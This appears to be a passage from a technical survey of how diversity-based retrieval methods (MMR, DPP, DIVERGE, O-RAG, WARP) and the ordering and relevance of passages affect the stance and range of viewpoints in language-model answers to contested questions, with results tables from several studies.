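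A developer can also try to use the prompt to correct for a one-sided selection of documents. Yang and colleagues warned the generator that the documents might over-represent one position. They instructed it to weigh the strongest evidence on each side, and to avoid adopting one side's framing if the question was genuinely contested. They tested this debiasing prompt with top-5 retrieval and with the quota.

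| Direction of skew | Share of added texts | Top-5 | Top-5 with prompt | Quota | Quota with prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support | 14.4% | +0.297 | +0.167 | +0.053 | −0.005 |
| Support | 18.9% | +0.373 | +0.256 | +0.153 | +0.024 |
| Opposition | 14.4% | −0.234 | −0.215 | +0.048 | −0.034 |
| Opposition | 18.9% | −0.325 | −0.291 | +0.038 | +0.019 |

With top-5 retrieval, the prompt reduced the tilt by about a third or more when the collection favoured support, but by only about a tenth or less when it favoured opposition. At the highest skew, MMR alone brought the tilt closer to 0 than the prompt alone did. An instruction to weigh both sides has limited effect when the generator may use only the documents it is given and few of them present one of those sides.

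The lowest scores came from combining the quota with the prompt. Some of this improvement may come from the model following the prompt, since an instruction to avoid one side's framing encourages answers that the judge will label neutral. Yang and colleagues did not combine MMR with the prompt, although a developer could easily use both.

### The same questions without the skew

Yang and colleagues repeated the test on the original, nearly even collection, which is closer to ordinary conditions because most collections have not had one-sided texts deliberately added to them. They compared plain top-5 retrieval with the combination of the quota and the prompt. GPT-5.4 rated the answers from 1 to 5 without being shown which method had produced them.

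| Measure | Top-5 | Quota with prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Stance score | +0.043 | +0.033 |
| Relevance | 4.72 | 4.88 |
| Support from the sources | 4.81 | 4.79 |
| Accuracy | 4.79 | 4.76 |
| Coverage of the arguments | 4.00 | 4.51 |

The stance score barely changed, but coverage rose by half a point. Two people who rated 50 pairs of answers also preferred the quota and prompt on coverage, by 0.35 and 0.43 points. Top-5 retrieval had therefore scored near 0 on stance with answers that left out more of the relevant arguments.

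This test cannot separate the effect of the quota from that of the prompt, and it did not include MMR. It remains unknown whether MMR would improve, reduce or not change coverage on an evenly divided collection. It could reduce coverage, since on factual benchmarks with little repetition MMR discarded passages needed to answer the questions.

### Ten answers to each question in DIVERGE

Hu and colleagues studied whether answers were too similar to one another rather than whether they favored one side. A language model tends to give similar answers when asked the same open-ended question several times, and the researchers tested whether varied retrieval could prevent this. They took 100 questions from each of two datasets and generated ten answers per question with each of four models.

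Infinity-Chat contains real requests to chatbots. Some questions in the sample, such as which mountains are cheapest to climb and how an experienced web developer could improve, have many good answers but no opposing sides. IssueBench contains writing requests about political issues. Some specify a stance, such as a request for a positive review of the social effects of the LGBTQ+ movement, so a generator that follows them should not produce a balanced answer.

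Each system searched the open web, and the generator received five passages. For MMR, Hu and colleagues re-ranked a pool of 20 passages. They list a relevance weight of 0.7, so the penalty for redundancy was probably weaker than in the experiment by Yang and colleagues.

They used two measures of variety. Semantic diversity is the average distance between the embeddings of the ten answers. For coverage diversity, a language model first breaks each answer into claims, each of which has to be a complete answer to the question and not merely a supporting reason. The software then goes through the claims from all ten answers and counts one as distinct if its cosine similarity to every distinct claim found so far is below 0.75. The score is

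$$\text{coverage diversity}=\frac{\text{number of distinct claims}}{\text{number of claims in all ten answers}}$$

A language model also graded the quality of each answer on five levels, from irrelevant to excellent.

The main results of the study combine diversity and quality in a single score, which makes the effect of MMR hard to see. For each question, Hu and colleagues rescaled both quantities to run from 0 for the worst method to 1 for the best, then took their harmonic mean. For GPT-5 mini on IssueBench, MMR raised the combined coverage score from 0.219 to 0.284, an increase of 30%. The underlying coverage diversity rose by only 6%, from 0.394 to 0.418, and quality fell slightly. The unscaled figures in the appendix are a better guide:

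| Dataset | Generator | Ordinary RAG | With MMR | With shuffled passages | DIVERGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infinity-Chat | GPT-5 mini | 0.467 | 0.469 | 0.487 | 0.818 |
| Infinity-Chat | GPT-5.1 | 0.465 | 0.475 | 0.475 | 0.770 |
| Infinity-Chat | GPT-OSS-120B | 0.383 | 0.389 | 0.420 | 0.782 |
| Infinity-Chat | Qwen3-235B | 0.331 | 0.315 | 0.386 | 0.823 |
| IssueBench | GPT-5 mini | 0.394 | 0.418 | 0.433 | 0.849 |
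| IssueBench | GPT-5.1 | 0.403 | 0.429 | 0.420 | 0.751 |
| IssueBench | GPT-OSS-120B | 0.344 | 0.347 | 0.413 | 0.858 |
| IssueBench | Qwen3-235B | 0.300 | 0.311 | 0.347 | 0.793 |

MMR raised coverage diversity in seven of the eight settings, but never by more than 0.026. Semantic diversity rose in four settings, fell in three and stayed the same in one. Quality changed little, by between −0.026 and +0.034 on the five-level scale. Randomly shuffling the passages increased coverage diversity more than MMR did in six settings.

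In most settings, DIVERGE roughly doubled coverage diversity or increased it further, with quality close to that of ordinary RAG. After the first answer, the language model lists the viewpoints covered so far, proposes a new one and writes a search query for it. The system then retrieves new passages and generates an answer from that viewpoint. DIVERGE uses an extended form of MMR that also penalises resemblance to passages from earlier rounds, but MMR alone achieved so little that most of the gain probably comes from proposing and searching for new viewpoints. The variety is spread over ten answers, so someone who reads only one gets a single viewpoint.

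### How the tilt can change while the variety stays the same

Ordinary MMR does little to make repeated answers differ, because it selects the same five passages every time for a given question and pool. The generator therefore probably wrote all ten answers from identical evidence. Shuffling at least varies the order in which the generator receives the passages.

Suppose top-5 retrieval returns five passages in favour of banning cars from city centres, and all ten answers make only the claim that cities should ban them. With one distinct claim among ten, coverage diversity, the measure used by Hu and colleagues, is 0.1. If MMR then brings in two passages against a ban and every answer presents both positions, there are two distinct claims among twenty, and coverage diversity is still 0.1. However, the stance score used by Yang and colleagues would fall from +1 to 0 on this question if a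 judge labelled the new answers neutral.

Coverage diversity could even fall. If "Cities should ban cars" and "Cities should not ban cars" had a similarity above 0.75, the software would count them as one claim, and the more balanced answers would score 0.05. Hu and colleagues tried thresholds from 0.70 to 0.85 and found that the ranking of the methods hardly changed, but a stable ranking does not show that the measure separates opposing claims at any of those thresholds.

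A high score can be equally misleading about opinion, since ten answers could recommend ten different kinds of ban.

The experiments also used different collections. Yang and colleagues created a majority whose documents probably repeated one another, so MMR had repetition to reduce. Hu and colleagues searched the open web and do not report how MMR changed the passages selected. The small effect of MMR on the answers in their experiment could mean that the generators did not use new material, or that MMR found little of it.

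### When varied documents do change the answers

In *Culinary Crossroads* (Hu, Morales-Garzón and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study by DIVERGE's lead developer, most of the variety that MMR added to the retrieved recipes did not reach the output. The study used RAG to adapt recipes from one Spanish-speaking culture to another. MMR raised the semantic diversity of the retrieved recipes from 0.462 to 0.527, but the diversity of the recipes that Llama 3.1 8B then wrote rose only from 0.152 to 0.164, and the variety of their ingredients fell slightly.

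The researchers suggest that the generator relied on the same parts of its input each time, and note that repeating a query returns identical results. Their system gave the generator a different subset of the retrieved recipes on each run and instructed it not to repeat its previous answers. With the same model, diversity rose to 0.269. Llama 3.1 8B is small and old by current standards, and recipes don't express viewpoints, but the result supports the idea that a generator needs different evidence on each run to vary its answers.

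A much larger study found that retrieval can make answers more varied. Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, tested 27 models on 155 topics, including disputed ones such as nuclear weapons. They broke the answers into claims and grouped claims that entailed each other. They then calculated the effective number of different claims with the same formula as the Vendi score, using each group's share of the claims instead of the eigenvalues. This number averaged about 940 without retrieval and about 1,600 with it.

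This does not contradict the DIVERGE results, because Wright and colleagues asked about each topic in 200 different ways and matched passages to each wording. They also shuffled the ranks of the more relevant passages, so the generators saw different evidence from one answer to the next. Across 13 groups of topics, divided by country, retrieval helped more where the web pages were more varied, with a correlation of 0.73. The researchers grouped claims by entailment, which is better suited to disagreement than a similarity threshold because a claim does not entail its opposite. But they did not record stance or test MMR.

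Varied selection can also widen the content of a single answer. In *Principled Content Selection to Generate Diverse and Personalized Multi-Document Summaries*, Padmakumar, Wang and colleagues (2025) used 245 news stories, each covered by ten articles that gave different answers to questions about the event. A language model broke the articles into short points, a DPP chose a varied set of points using embeddings, and the language model summarized them. The researchers measured the share of questions that a reader could answer correctly from the summary.

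| Generator | Summary from all the points | Summary from points chosen by the DPP |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 34.7% | 47.1% |
| GPT-4o | 54.4% | 58.1% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 56.8% | 59.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 34.6% | 36.5% |

Coverage rose for all four models even though the DPP gave them less material. Padmakumar and colleagues found that models summarising the full articles tended to neglect some of them depending on their position in the prompt, and that selecting points first made coverage more even. The gain was large for GPT-3.5 and modest for the others, but the coverage measure did not record which side a summary took.

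The effect of a diversity step may also depend on how many documents the generator receives. Thakur and colleagues had language models compare answers about customer reviews. With five documents, MMR beat top-k retrieval on 39 questions, lost on 8 and tied on 109, but with twenty it lost most of the comparisons that didn't end in a tie.

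## How language models weigh conflicting passages

Selecting passages for diversity can change which passages a language model receives without changing the view it reports, because its training already inclines it toward one view and the order and wording of the passages affect how much each one influences the answer. In other cases, one extra passage changes the answer far more than its share of the evidence justifies.

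### Three outcomes that studies often merge

An experimenter can force a model to choose between "yes" and "no", or let it write freely and label which way the answer leans, as the stance score of Yang and colleagues does. The experimenter can also list the views that the answer attributes to other people. The forced choice, the lean and the listed views can change separately.

Suppose a generator receives four passages supporting a car ban and writes: "City centres should ban cars. Residents report cleaner air and safer streets." If it also receives a fifth passage, from a shopkeeper who opposes the ban, it writes the same two sentences and adds that some shopkeepers have lost customers.

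| Outcome | Four passages for | Four for, one against |
|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | Yes | Yes |
| Tilt of the free answer | For (+1) | For (+1) |
| Views attributed to others | Residents in favour | Residents in favour, shopkeepers against |

The answer now covers both stances instead of one, but the first two measures record no change. A simple model shows why the conclusion can be so stable. Let the probability of choosing "yes" be

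$$P(\text{yes})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(b+\sum_i w_i s_i)}}$$

where b is the model's leaning before it reads anything, sᵢ is +1 for a supporting passage and −1 for an opposing one, and wᵢ is the weight of passage i. If b is 1 and every weight is 0.5, four supporting passages give a probability of 95%. The opposing passage lowers it to 92%, and it would need a weight above 3 to reverse the choice. Real models do not add up evidence this neatly, but experiments have varied each part of the formula: the prior leaning, the number of passages, and features that might give a passage more weight.

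A model's conclusion can also change while the content of its answer stays much the same. In *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5 answered yes when asked whether demands for democracy triggered the Arab Spring, and also mentioned economic grievances. After a brief counterargument, it answered no but still called democracy a prominent banner of the protests.

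*ConflictScore* (2026) uses separate prompts for three tasks: writing a plain report on a set of documents, presenting all perspectives, and answering with only A or B.

### The opinion a model brings from training

In *MillStone*, Triedman and Shmatikov (2025) required language models to choose a side on 107 disputed issues from ProCon, the website that Yang and colleagues also used. They tested five models on every issue and four more on the ten issues that divided the first five most. When the prompt contained no arguments, the model chose the same side at least 95% of the time in 222 of the 575 combinations of model and issue.

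Arguments often overcame these leanings, but each of the five models had issues on which even a one-sided set of arguments did not change its stance. In a few cases, a model shifted away from the position the arguments supported. For example, when Llama 3.1 8B received only arguments against a TikTok ban, its support for the ban rose by 12.2%.

When given no arguments, all five models also favoured the "pro" side on most issues, from 58% of issues for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 79% for Llama 3.1 8B. Chen and Choi found that retrievers lean towards "yes" too, so a model may receive passages that share its lean. An opposing passage added by MMR would then have to outweigh both the other passages and the model's own lean. The models' lean may partly reflect which sides of these debates are more popular in their training text.

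*What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) found that checkpoints from different stages of training OLMo 3, an open model, took policy stances in the same direction and differed only in strength. This suggests that a model's opinions do not come only from the final stages of training. Training may also affect whose arguments a model accepts. *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates* (2026) found that models were more receptive to left-leaning users than to right-leaning ones, but this order changed substantially with the political material used to adapt the models. The study measured whether models adopted a user's position, and they may respond differently to retrieved documents.

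A model's prior opinion also depends on how researchers ask for it. In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (Barmettler, 2026), 66 models agreed most with left-wing parties on a Swiss political questionnaire. But when eight leading models voted on 48 real Swiss referenda, most agreed more with centre and centre-right parties.

Barmettler also varied the information about each referendum, from a short summary to the full official booklet with the arguments for and against. The models' forced yes-or-no votes were 81% to 96% consistent across these conditions. Only Grok 4.20 shifted clearly in one direction, from 6% "yes" votes to 25%, a change that came from seven votes. Arguments from both sides therefore had little effect on how the models voted. The models may have memorized the results of some referenda, although those tested for this showed no significant drop in agreement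 with voters on referenda held after their release.

Short arguments can have similarly small effects. Alali and colleagues asked nine models about 24 political issues, then added an argument, often a single clause, against the side each model had taken. The models changed their stance in 45 of 216 cases. GPT-5 changed on 3 issues, Grok-3-mini on 1 and Mistral-7B on 14. Adding brief arguments for both sides changed 37 stances, and reversing the framing of the question changed 27, so some of the 45 changes probably reflect sensitivity to wording more than persuasion. The researchers labelled written answers, but many prompts named two sides and asked which was justified, so the task was close to a forced choice.

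### One argument, or many

Kaur (2025), in *Echoes of Agreement*, tested how much a single unopposed argument can change a model's answers. GPT-4 wrote one argument for and one against each of the 62 statements in the Political Compass Test, a questionnaire on subjects such as abortion, welfare and immigration, and Kaur checked the arguments' quality by hand. Four models then responded to the statements by choosing from a fixed set of options. Kaur converted their choices to a scale from −2 (disagreement) to +2 (agreement) and averaged the scores over ten runs with differently worded prompts.

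The model received the argument either with the statement or after giving a first answer. The table shows the average size of the change.

| Model | For, with the statement | Against, with the statement | For, after a first answer | Against, after a first answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command R | 1.07 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.96 |
| Llama 3.2 | 0.81 | 0.48 | 0.98 | 1.44 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.55 | 0.84 | 0.53 | 1.06 |
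| Mistral | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.96 | 1.43 |

A change of 1 is a quarter of the scale, so these are large effects for one argument. The first two columns are closer to RAG, where the model receives the passages with the question. Opinions on whether punishment matters more than rehabilitation changed easily, but opinions on some other statements, such as the claim that no one can feel naturally homosexual, were hard to change.

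The figures need some caution because they ignore direction. When Llama 3.2 saw an argument *against* the statement, its average position moved towards agreement, from −0.31 to +0.07. The sizes are also approximate, because the average positions in the paper's appendix sometimes imply a larger change than the table gives (1.07 instead of 0.82 for Mistral with a supporting argument). Each model saw only one side, so the study measures how persuasive an argument is when nothing contradicts it.

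Triedman and Shmatikov tested a situation closer to what MMR can create, comparing one-sided sets of arguments with sets that had three arguments on one side and one on the other. When Llama 3.1 405B was given only arguments against the Affordable Care Act, a US health insurance law, it chose the side against the law every time. When one of the arguments supported the law, it did so only 6.7% of the time. If the model already favoured the law, a single argument may have been enough to return it to that position. For eight of the nine models, a lone dissenting argument shifted choices by more than 50% on at least one issue.

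Such shifts are not universal. Claude 3.5 Haiku was evenly split on removing historic statues. It opposed removal 97.2% of the time after reading only arguments against it, and still did so 59.4% of the time when one argument in four favoured removal. These were forced choices, so they do not show how the model would have presented the dissenting argument in a free answer.

Models can also give a claim more weight when it is repeated. *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (Naphade, 2026) presents a dataset of 1,635 yes-or-no questions with 15,058 web passages, almost evenly divided between the two answers. In one experiment on 200 questions, four models received up to ten passages that all opposed their initial answer and were either distinct or paraphrases of a single passage. Distinct passages reversed 63% to 68% of the answers, depending on the model, and paraphrases reversed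 70% to 77%.

Answers that changed did so after fewer distinct passages (1.3 to 1.5 on average) than paraphrases (1.7 to 2.2). For Llama 3.1 70B, paraphrases became more effective than distinct passages only as the set grew beyond one or two. A language model wrote the paraphrases, while the distinct passages came straight from the web and were mostly weak, so clearer writing might explain part of the difference.

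Ross and colleagues found no such effect of repetition, but they asked about invented events, so the models had no prior answer for repetition to change.

If repetition does persuade models, MMR could reduce a majority's influence by removing paraphrases, even when it adds no opposing passage. The reduction might be small, since distinct passages on one side still reversed most answers. Adding an opposing passage may have a larger effect. When Naphade started each model with one passage for each side, further passages changed its answer much less often. In that setup, paraphrases influenced Llama 3.1 70B less than distinct passages did, but they still influenced some smaller models more.

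Studies conflict on whether larger models are more easily swayed by retrieved passages. Naphade found that, across ten Llama and Qwen models, the larger ones generally moved less in response to passages. Triedman and Shmatikov found that in three model families the smaller models were less swayed by a single dissenting argument. An engineer therefore cannot assume that a larger generator will be more or less sensitive to the passages MMR selects.

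### The order of the passages

In *When Evidence Conflicts*, Han, Lan and Kilicoglu (2026) gave six open-weight models 920 yes-or-no health questions, each with one correct web document and one incorrect one. Reversing the order of the two documents changed between 11.4% and 25.2% of the forced choices.

| Documents supplied | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 82.4% |
| Correct only | 91.6% |
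| Incorrect only | 42.5% |
| Correct, then incorrect | 82.5% |
| Incorrect, then correct | 71.4% |

All six models did better when the correct document came first. The difference ranged from 2 percentage points for Qwen3.5-9B to 19 for Phi-4. These models have at most 14 billion parameters, and the questions have right answers, but the same effect could determine which side of a dispute a model's answer supports.

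The advantage a model gives the first passage could also limit what MMR achieves. MMR picks the most relevant passage first, so if the system keeps that order, an opposing passage that MMR adds can come second at best. Shuffling the passages would spread the advantage across both sides over many answers, but each answer would still have one passage first.

The order of passages also affects free-text answers. *Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization* (2025) found that summaries of several news articles were closest in meaning to the article that came first in the input. The study measured how similar the content was, so it does not prove that the summaries took the first article's side.

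The effect of a passage's position varies widely. Naphade found that, when the evidence was balanced, Llama 3.1 70B was only 3.5% more likely to keep its initial answer if the passage confirming it came first. In *Words Speak Louder Than Order* (2026), a study of Google's Gemma 4, the description of a document's source shifted the model's preference between conflicting answers about four times as much as position did. The effect of position varied at least fivefold with the wording of the headers and how closely the two texts matched. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) found that position strongly affected many models' forced choices, but that a preference for certain sources could override this effect.

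Models may even differ in whether they favour earlier or later passages. Triedman and Shmatikov randomised the order of their arguments because an earlier study had found that larger models favoured later evidence. A test of MMR that keeps a fixed order cannot separate the effect of MMR's selection of passages from the effect of their order.

### Closeness to the question

Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, asked what makes a model follow one passage instead of another. They collected disputed questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer, and web passages supporting each answer. A model then read one "yes" passage and one "no" passage and had to choose, using only those texts. The researchers scored each passage by its win rate:

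$$\mathrm{WR}(p_{\text{yes}},q)=\mathbb{E}_{p\sim P_{q,\text{no}}}\big[\mathbf{1}[f(p_{\text{yes}},p,q)=\text{yes}]\big]$$

Here f is the model's choice on question q, and the average runs over the opposing passages p. A passage that is paired with five opposing passages, in both orders, appears in ten comparisons. If the model follows it in eight, its win rate is 80%.

For every model except GPT-4, passages whose embeddings were more similar to the question's had higher win rates. Wan and colleagues edited the passages to test whether relevance was the cause. Adding an opening line that said the text was about the question raised the win rate substantially. Adding scientific references or more information, or making the text sound more objective, had no effect or made the passage less convincing.

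Relevance may therefore help a passage twice, first to be selected, under both top-k retrieval and MMR, and then to influence the model's answer. An opposing passage that MMR selects despite its lower relevance could still have little effect on which side the model takes. However, the models in the experiment are now old, and GPT-4, the strongest of them, was the exception. Triedman and Shmatikov also object that the wording of the questions could bias the answers.

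### Refusals and unmentioned disagreement

Developers train some models to avoid taking sides, but adding documents to the prompt can make these models take a side. In Triedman and Shmatikov's trials on gun control, Claude Opus 4 refused to choose 83.3% of the time when the prompt contained no arguments. It stopped refusing when the prompt contained arguments, even balanced ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 98% of Barmettler's referendum questions when given a brief German summary, and 13% when given the full booklet. Grok 4.20, by contrast, refused more often when given longer texts.

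Comparing answers with and without documents can therefore conflate a change in the model's opinions with a change in which questions it answers. Comparing MMR with top-k retrieval mostly avoids this problem because both supply documents.

Training for even-handedness could also hide a change in the documents, if it leads the model to add a missing objection from memory. A model may instead leave out an objection that the documents contain.

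In *Hidden Commitment*, Assefa and Cho (2026) tested for such omissions with pairs of documents that gave incompatible answers to factual questions. They recorded which side each answer took and whether it mentioned the conflict. Even when instructed to describe any disagreement first, the small model Qwen 0.8B mentioned the conflict in only 35.3% of 1,500 answers. In one case, one document dated the first Pokémon game to 1996 and the other to 1989, and the model stated 1989 as fact.

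Assefa and Cho then found a direction in the model's internal activity that predicted almost perfectly which document the answer would follow. Pushing the activity along that direction changed the choice. Whether the model mentioned the conflict depended on a different direction, in a later layer. Intervening on that layer made the model acknowledge the conflict in up to 46 of 109 cases where the instruction had failed. In this model at least, choosing a side and reporting the disagreement are partly separate processes, so a diversity step could affect one without the other.

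Larger models can usually identify the disagreement when asked directly. The models that Naphade tested detected a conflict among the passages more than 89.8% of the time and correctly labelled which answer each passage supported more than 76.2% of the time. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to measuring the views a model attributes to others, although the models were asked to label the passages, not to describe the views in their own words. Accuracy was especially low when nearly all the passages took one side, as when one passage opposes a claim and four support it.

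Models are much worse at identifying which passages influenced their answers. Naphade asked Llama 3.1 70B which passage would change its answer most if removed, then removed each passage in turn to check. The model was right on 26% of the questions. To find out whether the passage that MMR added changed the answer, a developer would have to run the generator with and without it.

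## Experiments with selection rules that use opinion labels

An engineer can make MMR measure distance between opinions instead of embeddings, or use a selection rule that tries to match a chosen mix of opinions. Both approaches need a label for the opinion in each document. In the experiments so far, changing only MMR's distance measure achieved little, while rules that also had a target mix came much closer to that mix.

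### MMR with a distance based on framing

An early attempt, *Operationalizing Framing to Support Multiperspective Recommendations of Opinion Pieces*, kept MMR but changed its distance measure. Mulder and colleagues recommended Dutch newspaper opinion pieces that differed in framing, meaning which aspects of an issue they emphasise. They used a standard definition from communication research, in which a frame can define a problem, name its causes, judge them morally and recommend a remedy. In the car debate, one article might define the problem as dirty air, blame commuters and recommend a ban, while another might define it as failing shops, blame the council and recommend cheaper parking.

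The software looked for the problem in the title and opening paragraphs, for causes and moral judgements in the middle, and for remedies at the end, because three experts on news media had reported that opinion pieces tend to follow this order. It compared problems by their mix of topics, and causes and remedies by subject category. For moral judgements, it compared the sentiment of paragraphs on the same subject. MMR then used a weighted sum of the four resulting distances.

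When Mulder and colleagues switched MMR from pure relevance (λ = 1) to pure diversity (λ = 0) on 214 articles about four news topics, an average "viewpoint diversity" score rose from 0.55 to 0.79, while relevance fell from 0.58 to 0.27. However, the score measured only differences in topic, and the distance that MMR used was also partly based on a topic model. Mulder and colleagues acknowledge this overlap and call for a metric that separates viewpoint from topic. They had also used the score to tune the weights of the four components of the distance. Moral judgement, the only component that used sentiment, received the lowest weight allowed, 0.1, on all four news topics.

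The experiment's only baseline was ranking by relevance, so it cannot show whether framing worked better in MMR than ordinary content distance. The diversified lists also included articles from fewer publishers, apparently because MMR repeatedly selected the same few unusual articles.

The researchers then tested the method for two weeks on 2,076 active users of Blendle, a Dutch news platform, which showed three recommendations below each of 24 articles. Readers clicked on the diversified sets less often than on the relevant ones (a rate of 0.25 against 0.31), but finished articles from the two kinds of set and marked them as favourites about equally often. The loss of clicks was modest given that the diversified version ignored relevance altogether. The researchers did not ask readers whether they had noticed a wider range of opinions.

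### O-RAG adds labels before the search

Agrawal and colleagues added opinion labels to the documents without changing the retrieval method or its selection rule. Their system, O-RAG, uses a language model to find each subject that a document discusses, such as a fee or a hotel's breakfast, and to label the opinion about it. It then makes a separate version of the document for each subject and adds the labels to the text before the encoder computes an embedding.

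The labels for sentiment and intensity form a scale from −30 (strongly negative) to +30 (strongly positive), in steps of 10. The researchers compared the sentiment of 20 retrieved documents with that of the whole collection using the Wasserstein-1 distance, which measures how far the opinions in one set would have to move along the scale to match those in the other.

| Collection | Ordinary documents | With O-RAG | Reduction |
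|---|---|---|---|
| Forums for online sellers | 8.87 | 7.24 | 18% |
| Reviews of a Las Vegas hotel | 15.31 | 9.17 | 40% |
| Reviews of a Bangkok hotel | 19.15 | 14.54 | 24% |
| Reviews of a Honolulu hotel | 12.88 | 6.75 | 48% |

Five colleagues of the researchers also compared answers to 48 questions about the seller forums, without knowing which system had produced each answer. They had to choose the answer that better reflected "a diverse and holistic range of opinions", and they chose O-RAG's 79.2% of the time (95% interval 65.0% to 89.5%). The comparison therefore tested the breadth of the answers, not whether they reported the right proportions.

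Some of the improvement probably came from splitting the documents by subject. With labels from Claude Sonnet 4.5, the standard deviation of sentiment among the retrieved documents was 9.12 for ordinary documents, 11.56 for O-RAG, and 13.1 for documents that were split but not labelled. With Mistral Large, the corresponding figures were 6.53, 8.11 and 7.37, so the labels did help.

O-RAG also retrieved documents from a narrower range of authors on the seller forums. It covered 68.1% of business-size categories, compared with 78.3% for the ordinary system, and 75.6% of experience levels, compared with 81.2%. Agrawal and colleagues attribute the ordinary system's wider range to off-topic documents. Among on-topic documents, O-RAG covered more categories of both kinds. But it retrieved 340 of these, compared with the ordinary system's 238, and a larger set tends to include more kinds of author.

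The paper argues that MMR may discard one of two opposing documents, but these experiments do not test that claim because they did not include MMR. Four of the same researchers later included MMR in their work on WARP.

### WARP and the distance to a target

WARP, the system that Thakur and colleagues built, gives the selection rule a target. A language model first labels each document on the same seven-level scale. For each subject, the target is the share of opinions at each level across the collection, unless a developer supplies another one. WARP then looks for a small selection whose shares are as close as possible to the target, using the distance

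$$W_1(P,Q)=10\sum_{i=1}^{6}\big|F_P(s_i)-F_Q(s_i)\big|$$

Here P is the mix of opinions in the selection, Q is the target, and s₁ to s₇ are the seven levels. F(sᵢ) is the share of opinions at level sᵢ or lower, and the factor of 10 is the gap between neighbouring levels.

Suppose 60% of the reviews of a hotel's breakfast are at +20 and 40% are at −20. If all five selected reviews are at +20, the share at or below −20 is 0 in the selection and 0.4 in the target. The difference is also 0.4 at −10, 0 and +10, and zero at the other levels. The distance is therefore 10 × 4 × 0.4 = 16. Equivalently, 40% of the selected opinions would have to move 40 points to match the target.

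| Five selected reviews | Distance from the target |
|---|---|
| Five at +20 | 16 |
| Four at +20, one at −20 | 8 |
| Three at +20, two at −20 | 0 |
| Three at +20, two at −10 | 4 |
| Three at +20, two at +30 | 20 |

A measure that treated the levels as unrelated categories would give the last two selections the same score, even though one contains milder complaints and the other contains none.

The simplest version of WARP, the W₁ Minimizer, works as follows:

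1. It discards every document in the candidate pool that is not about the subject of the question.
2. It calculates what the distance would be after adding each remaining document.
3. It adds the document that gives the smallest distance, and uses relevance to break ties.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until it has enough documents.

If the breakfast pool contains only reviews at +20 and −20, the rule first picks a review at +20, which gives a distance of 16, compared with 24 for a review at −20. It then alternates between −20 and +20, and the distances after the five picks are 16, 4, 2.7, 4 and 0. The distance rises at the fourth pick because the closest mix of four reviews is two of each.

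This rule does not penalise repetition. Two copies of the same complaint could fill both places for negative opinions, so a developer would still need to remove duplicates.

A second version, W₁-MMR, is for pools with too few documents on the subject. It keeps all the candidates and scores each document d as

$$\lambda\,\mathrm{rel}(d)+(1-\lambda)\,\frac{\text{reduction in distance from adding }d}{\text{current distance}}$$

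This has the same form as MMR, but with a term for progress towards the target in place of the similarity penalty. A third version, WassRank OT, allots places in proportion to the target, much as PM-2 does, and then fills them all at once.

Unlike MMR, WARP can also search again when the pool has too few documents at a given level, for example with a query for the biggest complaints about breakfast.

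### What happened with and without a target

Thakur and colleagues tested these rules on about 8,000 documents from Amazon's seller forums, 14,000 hotel reviews from Yelp and 13,000 car reviews. They chose 26 subjects on which opinions differed, such as breakfast, the pool or fuel economy, and asked six questions about each. Every rule selected 20 documents from a pool of 200, with λ = 0.5 for MMR. The table gives the average distance from the target, followed by the share of selected documents about the right subject.

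| Selection rule | Seller forums | Hotel reviews | Car reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k retrieval | 10.33 (42.9%) | 13.60 (40.1%) | 13.33 (27.0%) |
| MMR | 10.31 (43.5%) | 8.67 (14.2%) | 9.64 (11.3%) |
| MMR with an opinion distance | 10.44 (43.5%) | 8.59 (12.4%) | 10.02 (10.6%) |
| DPP on opinion labels | 11.69 (41.2%) | 5.63 (78.8%) | 7.38 (69.2%) |
| W₁-MMR | 5.86 (44.6%) | 4.02 (19.4%) | 3.41 (21.8%) |
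| W₁ Minimizer | 8.84 (51.4%) | 2.76 (93.8%) | 4.14 (85.8%) |
| WassRank OT | 5.71 (44.4%) | 2.52 (92.2%) | 3.87 (82.9%) |

(In another version of the paper, Thakur and colleagues give 13.03 for top-k retrieval on the hotel reviews. The figure of 13.60 matches the average of their results for the ten hotel subjects.)

MMR reduced the distance by 36% on the hotel reviews and 28% on the car reviews. On the seller forums, it made almost no difference and did not increase the distance. These averages are not what one would expect if MMR regularly discarded the less common opinion, but they do not show what happened to any particular pair of opposing documents.

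Replacing the embedding distance in MMR with a distance between opinion labels changed very little, probably because of the same limitation MMR had in the toy model. Once a selection contains a review at every level, all the remaining candidates receive the same penalty, and relevance decides the rest. With seven levels and 20 places, that could leave 13 places to relevance. A level that should have eight places but has only one gets no preference over the others.

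W₁-MMR used the same labels and kept the whole pool, but had a target. Compared with MMR with an opinion distance, its distance was 44% lower on the seller forums, 53% lower on the hotel reviews and 66% lower on the car reviews. This is the best evidence in the experiment that a target matters as well as a distance. However, the comparison favours W₁-MMR, because it is designed to reduce the quantity that the table reports.

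The exact formula for the distance to the target mattered much less. Thakur and colleagues also tried a version of the Minimizer that ignored the order of the levels, and it did only slightly worse than the version with the Wasserstein distance. Its distance was 8.87 on the seller forums, 3.00 on the hotel reviews and 4.54 on the car reviews.

The seller-forum results are the least certain. When the researchers compared the methods question by question, W₁-MMR reduced the distance by 20% and the Minimizer by 59%, but the averages in the table imply reductions of 43% and 14%. Differences this large suggest that a few questions strongly influenced the results.

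Some of the distance for top-k retrieval may not be a fault. Two of the six questions on each subject asked for only one side, such as "What are the biggest complaints about breakfast?" The target depended on the subject, not the question, so a retriever that returned only complaints would have answered this question well but scored badly.

### How off-topic reviews affected the result

On the hotel reviews, MMR brought the mix of opinions closer to the target, but only about three reviews in each set of 20 were about the right subject, compared with about eight for top-k retrieval. Reviews of breakfast are similar to one another, so the similarity penalty steers MMR away from them, much as it did from the needed paragraphs on HotpotQA.

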